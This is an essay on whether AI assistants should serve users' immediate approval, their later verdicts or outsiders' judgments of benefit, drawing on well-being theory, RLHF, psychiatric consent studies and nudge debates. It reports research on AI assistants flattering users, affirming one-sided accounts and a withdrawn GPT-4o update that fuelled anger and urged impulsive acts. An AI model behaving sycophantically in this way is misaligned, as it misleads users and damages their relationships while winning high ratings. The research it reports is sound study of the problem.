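# Whose judgment of benefit should an AI assistant serve when a satisfied user seems to be harmed?

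## How a satisfied user and an observer can disagree about benefit

People bring AI assistants such as ChatGPT family quarrels and hard decisions as well as code and homework. Researchers call the work of getting AI systems to serve the right thing "alignment", and they call the thing a system should serve or maximise, such as a user's instructions, preferences or well-being, its "alignment target". Companies train assistants partly on approval. People rate answers or choose between them, and training makes the approved kind of answer more common. Approval is a good guide when a user can see at once whether an answer did the job. It is a less reliable guide for advice about a person's life, because a user can like an answer that seems to somebody else to have left the user worse off.

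In an invented case, Dana describes a quarrel with her sister to an assistant, which tells her she is right. She rates the answer highly and breaks off contact. Three months later she says she is glad she did, but a counsellor who knows her thinks she has become more isolated. The assistant had only Dana's account, and Dana might have judged the whole thing differently if she had heard her sister's side.

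Whether the exchange benefited Dana can be judged in four ways. Her stated satisfaction is the approval a user expresses during or just after an exchange. Her retrospective endorsement is her own verdict three months later, once the consequences have had time to appear. Her idealized judgment is the verdict she would reach with full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. The counsellor's view is a third-party assessment, which could also come from a relative, a researcher with a questionnaire or another AI model. Dana's two actual verdicts agree, the counsellor disagrees with them, and her idealized judgment is unknown because nobody can observe it.

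The first part of the story closely resembles an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model. Some talked to a version made to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed and validated more than the facts warranted, and others talked to a version that was not. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more convinced that they had been right. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The measurements stopped when the conversation did, so they don't show what happens by month three. Willingness to repair is also a rough guide to the participant's own good, since an apology partly benefits the other person and some relationships are better left broken.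 Still, the same answers raised approval and produced an effect that a counsellor might well worry about.

### Truth, evidence and authority

Arguments about someone like Dana tend to treat three separate questions as one: what makes it true that she benefited, whose judgment is the best evidence that she did, and whose judgment has the authority to direct the assistant. A person who is the right answer to one of these questions can be the wrong answer to another.

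If the counsellor understands Dana's situation better than Dana does, the counsellor's judgment is good evidence of whether Dana is being harmed. But that judgment doesn't determine what the harm is. If isolation is bad for Dana, it was bad before anyone noticed it. Nor does better understanding entitle the counsellor to have Dana's assistant argue for a reconciliation. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund was writing about political power. In a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, Estlund used the example of giving economists more votes because they know best, and objected that some further principle has to connect the knowledge to the power.

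In private life, consent can supply part of that connection. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, points out that a client goes to a lawyer or a doctor to benefit from superior knowledge and judgment. Dana did ask for advice, but it is much less clear whether, by asking, she agreed to let an assistant resist her wishes.

Dana's position on the day is the reverse of the counsellor's. She is angry and has heard only one side, so her rating is weak evidence of how the advice will work out for her. But it is her sister and her life, which is a strong reason for the assistant to take direction from her. These two points are compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and someone could combine a highly elitist view of what is good for people with a complete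 ban on paternalism (interfering with a person's choice for their own good and without their consent).

On some theories, the judgment of a fully informed Dana helps determine what is good for the actual Dana. But the fully informed Dana is hypothetical, so nobody can ask her and use her answer as evidence.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Its developers would look for evidence of benefit in delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, instead of measuring success by the user's momentary approval. The user would still choose the assistant's role and could overrule its objections.

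### What benefit might consist in

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The standard theories fall into three families, and each seems to favour a different judge of benefit.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by intensity and duration, so Dana's relief on the day counts, and so does every lonely evening afterwards. Only Dana feels these, which favours her own reports, though a hedonist would want many reports over months and would give little weight to a single rating. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they most value while nothing they seem to be doing is real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The objection applies to Dana if her contentment rests on a false picture of her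 sister, because a hedonist can count the falsehood against that contentment only where it leads to pain or missed pleasure.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. If only present desires count, Dana's rating nearly settles whether she benefited. Derek Parfit's imagined drug is a problem for simply adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime. It gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving each morning, which a free supply then satisfies. Few people would think a life better for containing more of these satisfied cravings. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, which favours the later Dana, who has had time to take stock. But a monk raised from childhood in a monastery may choose to stay only because he cannot imagine anything else, so other theorists turn to the desires a person would have with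 full information. This seems to support idealized judgment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a difficulty. If an informed Dana would want a reconciliation and the actual Dana does not, arranging one satisfies no desire she has. Anyone who insists that it would still benefit her has adopted an objective-list theory and is using hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on the list.

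Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person over and above the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Perfectionists, who form one branch, explain the list by what perfects human nature. Objective-list theories give the counsellor's judgment more weight, since an outsider can see that Dana has lost a relationship whether or not she minds losing it. Critics usually object that such theories are elitist, and there are two common replies. Some theorists put autonomy on the list, so that running her own life is itself good for Dana and an outsider must take that into account. Others adopt a hybrid theory on which friendship benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it, so the verdict depends partly on Dana's own attitude. Even if friendship is on the list, whether the counsellor is right depends on what Dana's relationship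 with her sister was like.

*Positive Alignment* offers a hopeful way to avoid the dispute. It suggests that virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which bring satisfaction and then happiness, so an assistant could aim at all of these goods together. That may hold for many people over many years, but it gives little help in exchanges like Dana's, where the choice of judge matters because her contentment suggests benefit while her isolation suggests harm.

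### How ratings become a training signal

Developers do not wait for philosophers to agree. They train on what somebody recorded, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. It starts from a language model that can already answer questions. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Some forms offer eight grades of preference, but developers commonly reduce the mark to better or worse. From these choices they train a preference model (also called a reward model), a second model that takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

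P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a two-point lead gives answer A about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

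The score contains no information about what happened after the rater chose. Using it as a guide to benefit therefore assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) put this assumption at the centre of their critique in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that training for immediate satisfaction can worsen long-run harms such as fading skills and emotional dependence, though they do not blame training alone for these harms.

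The rater also doesn't have to be the user. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the method, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who followed the company's written instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) acknowledges that the contractors could not see the context in which a prompt or answer would appear. If Dana's question had been among the prompts, a stranger would have picked the better reply. This would have been a kind of third-party assessment, but it would have covered the text and hardly anything about Dana's life.

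Users' own ratings can also influence training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch. The company had changed several things at once, but it thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Lambert, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, raises the related open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Newer training methods avoid relying on human preference where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but no program can check advice about a sister.

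### Gabriel's six alignment targets

The InstructGPT researchers said that they had aligned their model to the user's inferred intention "for simplicity". They chose this from a list of six things an AI system might serve in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). The last column applies each to Dana.

| Alignment target | The assistant does what… | With Dana, it would… |
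|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user literally tells it to do | answer the question exactly as she worded it |
| Expressed intentions | the user means by the instruction | work out whether she wants a verdict, comfort or help deciding |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows they prefer | infer from the broken contact that she wants distance |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | estimate what she would want after hearing her sister |
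| Interests | is best for the user, objectively speaking | weigh the lost relationship whether or not she misses it |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | also consider what she owes her sister |

Gabriel's doubts about revealed preferences matter most here because choices are the easiest data to collect. Some of these doubts are practical. Any stretch of behaviour is consistent with many underlying goals, so an observer has to add contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Dana may be silent because she wants peace, wants to punish, or wants her sister to ring first. Behaviour is also uninformative about what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies, where judging this correctly may matter a great deal.

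Gabriel sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should carry any authority. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction, a strong bias towards the present or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And preferences adapt, so a person with few opportunities may come to want little. Gabriel's argument is about behaviour rather than expressed opinion, so it only partly applies to a star rating. The point about self-harming choices does apply, since ignorance could lead Dana to give a top rating as easily as it could lead her to act against her own interests.

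Informed preferences and interests also have problems as standards of benefit. To serve informed preferences, a developer must correct the preferences people actually show, so observation alone can no longer settle what to serve. Full information may not help either if David Hume was right that a well-informed and consistent person can still want something self-destructive. Gabriel sees more promise in interests, arguing that people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, relationships, self-worth) than about what rationality requires. But people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest, as theft shows, and interests alone do not determine how to weigh one person's claims against another's. Gabriel ultimately favours principles that let the user direct the assistant within objective limits, which raises the question of who may choose those principles.

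The list has no separate entry for time, so Dana's rating and her verdict three months later would both count as evidence of what she prefers, even though she gave the rating before she had lived with the result.

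## The user's approval in the moment

Dana gave her rating before she had lived with the result, but she knew far more about her sister than the assistant did. John Stuart Mill based a general argument on this kind of knowledge in *On Liberty* (1859), and that argument is still the best reason to take a user's approval seriously.

Mill argued first that, close attachments aside, nobody cares about a person's well-being as much as that person does. His second point was that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Somebody who overrules them has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and Mill thought an outsider was as likely as not to misapply even the true ones to a particular case. For example, an assistant might sensibly presume that family ties are worth repairing. That would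 be bad advice for a woman whose sister had been stealing from her for years, but the assistant would not know about the stealing unless she mentioned it.

Mill thought the mistakes people make when left to themselves, even against good advice, do far less damage than letting others force their idea of the good on them. He also expected the public to interfere wrongly more often than not, since public opinion about private conduct is at best some people's view of what is good for others, and often only reflects their own tastes.

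An assistant usually knows less about a user than a neighbour does. It has what the user typed and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations. The company behind it knows even less about any one person, and has commercial interests of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that one default personality could not capture every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If employees replaced ratings with their own picture of a good life, they would apply one set of presumptions to all of those people. Ratings are a crude check on that. They are also easy to collect, because a user can press a button in a second, while still remembering what they wanted, and nobody has to trace them three months later.

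Mill was arguing against compulsion, so the argument supports less than it may seem to. He was happy for people to offer advice and warnings, and even to press them on someone who had not asked, as long as that person remained the "final judge". He wished that manners allowed people to point out one another's faults more freely. On this view, the decision about her sister remains Dana's, but the assistant has no duty to agree with her or to assume that the answer she likes most is the best one.

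She knows how she feels and what has happened to her, but to rate the advice well she would also have to judge its guesses about what her sister was thinking. People often ask for advice because they don't trust their own judgment of a matter. Mill saw a similar difficulty with education. He thought buyers were generally good judges of things that satisfy a taste or a practical need, but that the people who most need teaching usually want it least, and wouldn't know how to find it if they did want it.

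### Where a rating is good evidence

For some requests, the user knows what they wanted, can see whether they got it, and is unlikely to change their mind later. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see at once whether the total is right, someone who asks for a script can see whether it runs, and someone who wanted a politer version of an email can tell whether it sounds like them. When the request is purely a matter of taste, approval comes close to settling whether the user benefited, since a person who asked for a funny limerick and laughed got the benefit they wanted.

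Disapproval is probably more informative than approval. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users give it both to answers that are right and to answers that only look right.

Users may be able to check a result without being able to check how it affects them. Denton and colleagues point to students who use AI to get past a gap in their skills and come away with a false sense of competence. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Whether lost skill counts as harm depends partly on the person's goals. It harms a student who needs to pass an exam, but not a shopkeeper who never wanted to learn spreadsheet formulas.

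Personal advice lacks most of the features that make these cases easy. The outcome comes later and depends on other people, and the user never sees how things would have gone with different advice. Anderson and colleagues are concerned with settings like this, where what a user wants to hear can differ sharply from what they need to hear. For example, the answer that helps Dana might disappoint her at first.

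### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used data from Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to compare users' ratings with the content of their conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

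Each of these has a matching kind of distortion. In reality distortion, the assistant leads a user towards false beliefs, for instance by confirming that a partner is manipulative after hearing only one side of the story. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral questions over to the assistant and accepts its verdicts on who is "toxic" or what ought to matter in a relationship. In action distortion, the user hands over decisions that should express their own values, such as what to say in a break-up message, and sends the assistant's text unchanged.

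This standard is narrower than well-being, since a person could have accurate beliefs, authentic values and fitting actions and still be miserable. The researchers chose these three conditions because failing any of them can lead people to do things they later regret. But a transcript seldom shows a user's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, that is, whether the conversation was of a kind that could produce it.

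Researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as severe.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the work gives rates of roughly 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Even at 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

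About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, against less than 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. The risk was therefore lowest in the kind of work where users can most easily check the answer. Dana's question belongs to the category with the highest rate. Assistants that distorted reality mostly did so by agreeing with the user, most often about what a third person thought or felt. The users in these conversations were seldom passive, since they asked whether they were right and then built on the assistant's agreement.

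Mill limited his argument to adults with an ordinary amount of understanding, and some of these users were in no state to judge well. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for distortion was higher when users were more vulnerable.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. The pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise simply because people enjoy discussing relationships more than debugging.

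They also looked at conversations with signs that a distortion had taken hold. In some, the user had adopted a false belief and appeared to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Approval in these cases was again above the baseline. In others, the user had let the assistant direct a judgment or an action and often regretted it. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant, then came back with remarks like "it wasn't me". Approval was well below the baseline when the assistant had directed the user's judgment or action.

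This is what we would expect if users give lower ratings only for harm they notice. But the method itself produces some of the difference in approval, because a classifier for regret will find unhappy users, while one for newly adopted beliefs will pick up remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from happy ones. The transcripts are stronger evidence. Among users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs, some had lost money or damaged relationships, yet most of them kept believing and so had no reason to press thumbs-down.

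There are other reasons to be cautious about the ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the part that worried the researchers. Users also had no alternative answer to rate for comparison. Many of the worrying conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who stay that long probably like what they are getting. Finally, users chose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic thinks this over-represents both very good and very bad experiences.

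The grading is another weak point. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, although the analysis of ratings depended on the line between them. The grader was also an outsider in Mill's sense. If it marked Dana's conversation as reality distortion, it would do so without her sister's account either.

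A conversation can also have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor could do damage, but most patients are right to defer. Users' high ratings might partly reflect a stable wish to hand over some decisions. Even so, the ratings count against the assumption that users will recognise a distorting conversation and rate it poorly.

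### Experiments with flattering assistants

Ratings collected in ordinary use can't show how the same people would have responded to a different answer. Cheng and colleagues made that comparison by randomly assigning people to different answers, and published their results in *Science* in March 2026. The live-chat study described earlier was one of three such experiments.

They first measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did this 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they were, the models still affirmed their actions 51% of the time. The models also affirmed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a former supervisor's signature. The models tested included older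 ones such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its own models but has not disappeared.

The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or sided with the forum. The third was the live chat. The table gives the difference between people who got sycophantic replies and people who did not.

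| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these percentages correspond to about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had got non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got sycophantic ones.

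Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the two experiments for which the researchers give percentages on trust and return use, participants trusted the model's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. A developer who compared the two versions on any of these measures would have seen the sycophantic one score higher.

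The second experiment also distinguished approval from influence by varying who participants thought had written the replies. An AI wrote them all, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. These participants rated the replies more highly, but the label made no detectable difference to how much a sycophantic reply changed people's conviction that they were right or their willingness to make amends.

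Users' approval probably didn't reflect the problem partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. It is hard to mark a reply down for leaving something out if you don't know it is missing. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say they chose their assistant because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated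 the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

Feeling understood is a real benefit, and a hedonist would count the pleasure of it as good in itself. But a single rating covers both that feeling and the quality of the advice, so Dana's high rating might mean that the assistant helped her think or that it was good company while she was angry.

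The same researchers also give a reason to read the *Science* results cautiously. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that validated the user with replies that disapproved. They had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral assistant, and in their test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced perspective-taking. These measures differ from conviction and willingness to repair, so both sets of results can be right, but the effect of flattery alone may still be smaller than the table suggests.

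### Whether the user loses by not apologising

Cheng and colleagues describe a willingness to repair a relationship as "prosocial", which emphasizes the other person's benefit. If the assistant talks Dana out of an apology she owes her sister, her sister is the first to lose. Dana also loses only if she values the relationship or will be lonely without it.

The experiments can't separate these cases. Two of them used imagined quarrels, so the participants had no relationship to lose. The largest effects in the table come from those two, and they show how replies change people's judgment but don't measure harm to the participants. Only the live chat concerned real relationships. The effect on repair was smallest there, and it was measured by what people said they were willing to do.

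The rise in conviction more plausibly harms the user. The forum had judged the person in the imagined quarrels to be wrong, so unless the forum was mistaken, participants who became surer they were right were moving away from the truth. Dana needs to understand her own part in the quarrel accurately, whatever she decides to do about it. Mill's case for trusting her also rests on her understanding of her own circumstances. If an answer distorts her understanding of the quarrel, she is less able to judge that answer, so her approval becomes weaker evidence that it helped her even as her approval rises.

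This applies only if she was wrong to begin with. Some people blame themselves too readily, and firmly telling them "you did nothing wrong" may correct a mistake. An average across 800 conflicts does not show which participants became more accurate and which became less so.

### When developers train on approval

A preference model does not have to copy every fault in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations ending at a point where an assistant might confirm an unfounded belief or take over a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled whether each answer supported disempowerment.

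The researchers then had the preference model pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the groups grew, disempowering answers should have become more common among the winners if the model favoured them, or rarer if it penalised them. Their share did not change much in either direction. The model did not favour such answers as strongly as raw thumbs data might suggest, but it did not reliably penalise them either.

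The result is rough because the prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, and the grader was noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed equivalent. In other cases, the advice was identical and the label depended on whether the assistant had added a phrase like "but you know best".

OpenAI gave users' approval a more direct role in training when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

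Approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. It sided with the users and later described this as "the wrong call". Approval had helped to shape the update, so a trial that measured approval was a poor way to find out whether that influence had made the model worse. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

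OpenAI gave no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed. Users' reactions also helped to end the episode. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. What it saw led it to start changing the model's instructions on Sunday night.

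## The user's verdict afterwards

Three months later, Dana says she is glad she broke off contact. Her anger has cooled, and she knows things she could only guess at on the day, such as whether her parents took sides and how a Sunday feels without her sister's call. The verdict is also still hers, which avoids Mill's worry that outsiders will replace a person's idea of a good life with their own. Some Claude users later regretted messages it had drafted for them, and a rating given on the day could not have recorded that.

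Even after three months, Dana can judge only so much, because she still hasn't heard her sister's side and can't know how the spring would have gone if she had rung to apologise.

### Consent after the fact

Philosophers have mostly discussed later verdicts as a way to justify interfering with people. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will one day recognize they were wise. Dworkin called this future-oriented consent, because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. For adults, Dworkin relied more on the protections that fully rational people would agree to in advance. Rosemary Carter gave actual later consent a larger role in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), arguing that people can give up their right against interference by consenting before or after the fact. Carter excluded consent that the interference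 itself had produced by distorting the person's judgment.

The psychiatrist Alan Stone brought a similar idea into mental health law in 1975 with his "thank you" theory of civil commitment (the legal power to hold someone in hospital for treatment). Stone wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and commit people only where they stood to benefit. Commitment would require a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. In a review of Stone's book, Jonas Robitscher quotes Stone's proposed test, which was whether a reasonable man, given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with a known range of results.

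Despite the theory's name, a commitment can pass this test even if the patient never says thank you. The test depends on what a reasonable man would accept, which is closer to idealized judgment than to anything a patient says after going home. By contrast, Dworkin's wager is a forecast about a real person, and Carter's subsequent consent has to come from one.

Later consent is hard to treat as a licence to act because it doesn't exist yet when the parent or doctor has to decide. At most, they can have good reason to expect it. If the patient never thanks the doctor, the doctor has locked someone up on a failed prediction. Even if the patient does, it is odd to suppose that the thanks made the doctor's action permissible while the patient was still refusing. A grateful patient may have forgiven the doctor or dropped a complaint, which is different from having given permission.

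This problem doesn't arise when a user's later endorsement is treated only as evidence of benefit. What Dana says in June can be good evidence of how a choice in March affected her, regardless of who had the right to make it.

### What involuntary patients said later

Psychiatrists have long asked people admitted to hospital against their will for such verdicts. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, staff widely believe that patients' later gratitude makes up for the coercion. The paper cites an earlier review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. The range is wide partly because researchers worded the question differently and asked it at different times.

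Two larger studies began in 2003, one at sites in 11 European countries and one in 22 hospitals across England. In both, researchers interviewed patients in the first week and later asked them to rate the admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"). The table counts anyone who answered above 5 as thinking it right.

| Time since admission | Where | Patients who answered | Share of all eligible patients | Thought the admission right |
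|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 11 European countries | 1,732 | 37% | 55% |
| Three months | 11 European countries | 1,497 | 32% | 63% |
| One year | England | 396 | 25% | 40% |

The last row of the table comes from a different group of patients, so the table doesn't show that approval collapsed between three months and a year. At the English site in the European study, 54% of patients thought at three months that their admission was right. The one-year figure is also uncertain because most patients are missing from it. Of 1,570 eligible patients, half agreed to a first interview, and researchers reached only about half of those a year later. The true share who thought their admission was right could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the missing patients thought it was wrong, to about 85%, if they all thought it was right.

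Approval at three months ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences in diagnosis, symptoms and circumstances did not explain the variation. Some hospitals may have treated people better, or patients in some places may be more willing to agree with doctors. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

In England, satisfaction in the first week helped to predict the verdict a year later. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 went with 27% higher odds of thinking the admission right, while diagnosis and the severity of symptoms made no clear difference. This supports using early ratings, since they evidently carry some information about how a person will look back. But the rating and the later verdict are not independent evidence, because a trusting person may give high marks both times.

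Patients' state of mind when they give their verdict matters too. At the Maudsley Hospital in London, researchers followed up 94 patients who had lacked the mental capacity to make their main treatment decision when they arrived. About a month later, 35 had regained it, and 29 of those (83%) said that the right decisions had been made for them. Of the 49 who had not regained capacity but could answer the question, 20 (41%) agreed.

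The patients best able to judge were also the most approving, but this supports the "thank you" theory less strongly than it first appears to. The capacity test partly concerns whether patients appreciate that they are ill and that treatment might help, so a patient who has come to agree with the doctors is more likely to pass it. The researchers also acknowledged that some patients may have said what they thought would get them home sooner.

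The same difficulty arises with patients who disapprove. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought that the admission had been wholly necessary or that they had been psychotic. They described themselves as angry, stressed or perfectly well. Their doctors could dismiss these verdicts as symptoms, but a doctor who dismisses every unfavourable verdict this way is no longer using patients' verdicts as evidence.

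Gratitude doesn't measure recovery either. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found that patients made only limited health and social gains, on average, in the year after an involuntary admission. A patient might be grateful to have been kept safe during a crisis but not be much better a year later.

### Before or after?

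Policy-makers face a similar question. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. For example, an employer might enrol all its staff in a pension but let them opt out. The aim was to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This standard does not settle when people should make that judgment, although it seems to leave the verdict to them.

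*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) acknowledges the ambiguity and distinguishes the cases. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets them, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wants to stop smoking and is glad when gruesome pictures on the cigarette packet make him quit. It doesn't matter when Luke and Ted make their judgments, because they want the result both before and after the intervention.

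Jonathan used to enjoy talking on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He would have rejected this change beforehand, but he endorses it now. Mary's case is harder because her preference depends on which health plan is the default. She prefers the cheap plan with thin cover if she starts with that one, and the expensive plan with generous cover if she starts with that one. If surveyed afterwards, she would report being fully satisfied with either default.

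Sunstein concluded that somebody has to choose between Mary's two plans by looking at her welfare directly, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Her own verdict matters less, but it can still rule out a plan she turns out to dislike.

The economist Robert Sugden had started the exchange with *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, in which he accused Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of their phrase. He argued that one reading covers many cases but doesn't answer the charge of paternalism, while the other respects what people want but covers only a narrow range of cases, mainly people like Ted who know they lack self-control. Sunstein replied that he and Thaler had never denied being paternalists, and that the phrase was meant to limit what a paternalist may do.

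Sugden replied that a verdict given afterwards is no more settled than one given before. In Sunstein's example, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he would lose without it, and Sunstein supposed that Thomas would then be content. Sugden answered that Thomas might look at a medical website shortly before the operation, read mostly about the risks, and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on how someone has just described the options, it cannot settle how the doctor ought to describe them. Sugden thought Thaler and Sunstein therefore had to assume that people have stable "latent" preferences, and he saw no psychological basis for that assumption.

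A follow-up question to Dana would have the same effect as Thomas's website. Both "Are you glad you stood up for yourself?" and "Do you miss your sister?" would prompt her to say yes, and she could mean both answers on the same afternoon.

### Gratitude that the intervention produced

Sunstein mentions the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith, after long torture, loves Big Brother. If later endorsement proved benefit, the torturers would have done Winston good. The argument behind the example is that endorsement is evidence of benefit only if people are less likely to give it when they have been made worse off. Some treatments produce endorsement whether they help or not, so a person's endorsement after such a treatment is no evidence of benefit, however sincere it is.

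Carter's exception deals with this in principle, but applying it requires telling manufactured gratitude from ordinary persuasion, which is hard because most good advice also changes how people see things. The warnings changed Jonathan's attitude by drawing his attention to a real danger. If phoning while driving were harmless, accurate information about it would not have changed his mind. Brainwashing works equally well for truths and falsehoods, so a reasonable check is whether the same process would have left the person just as grateful if what it taught them had been false.

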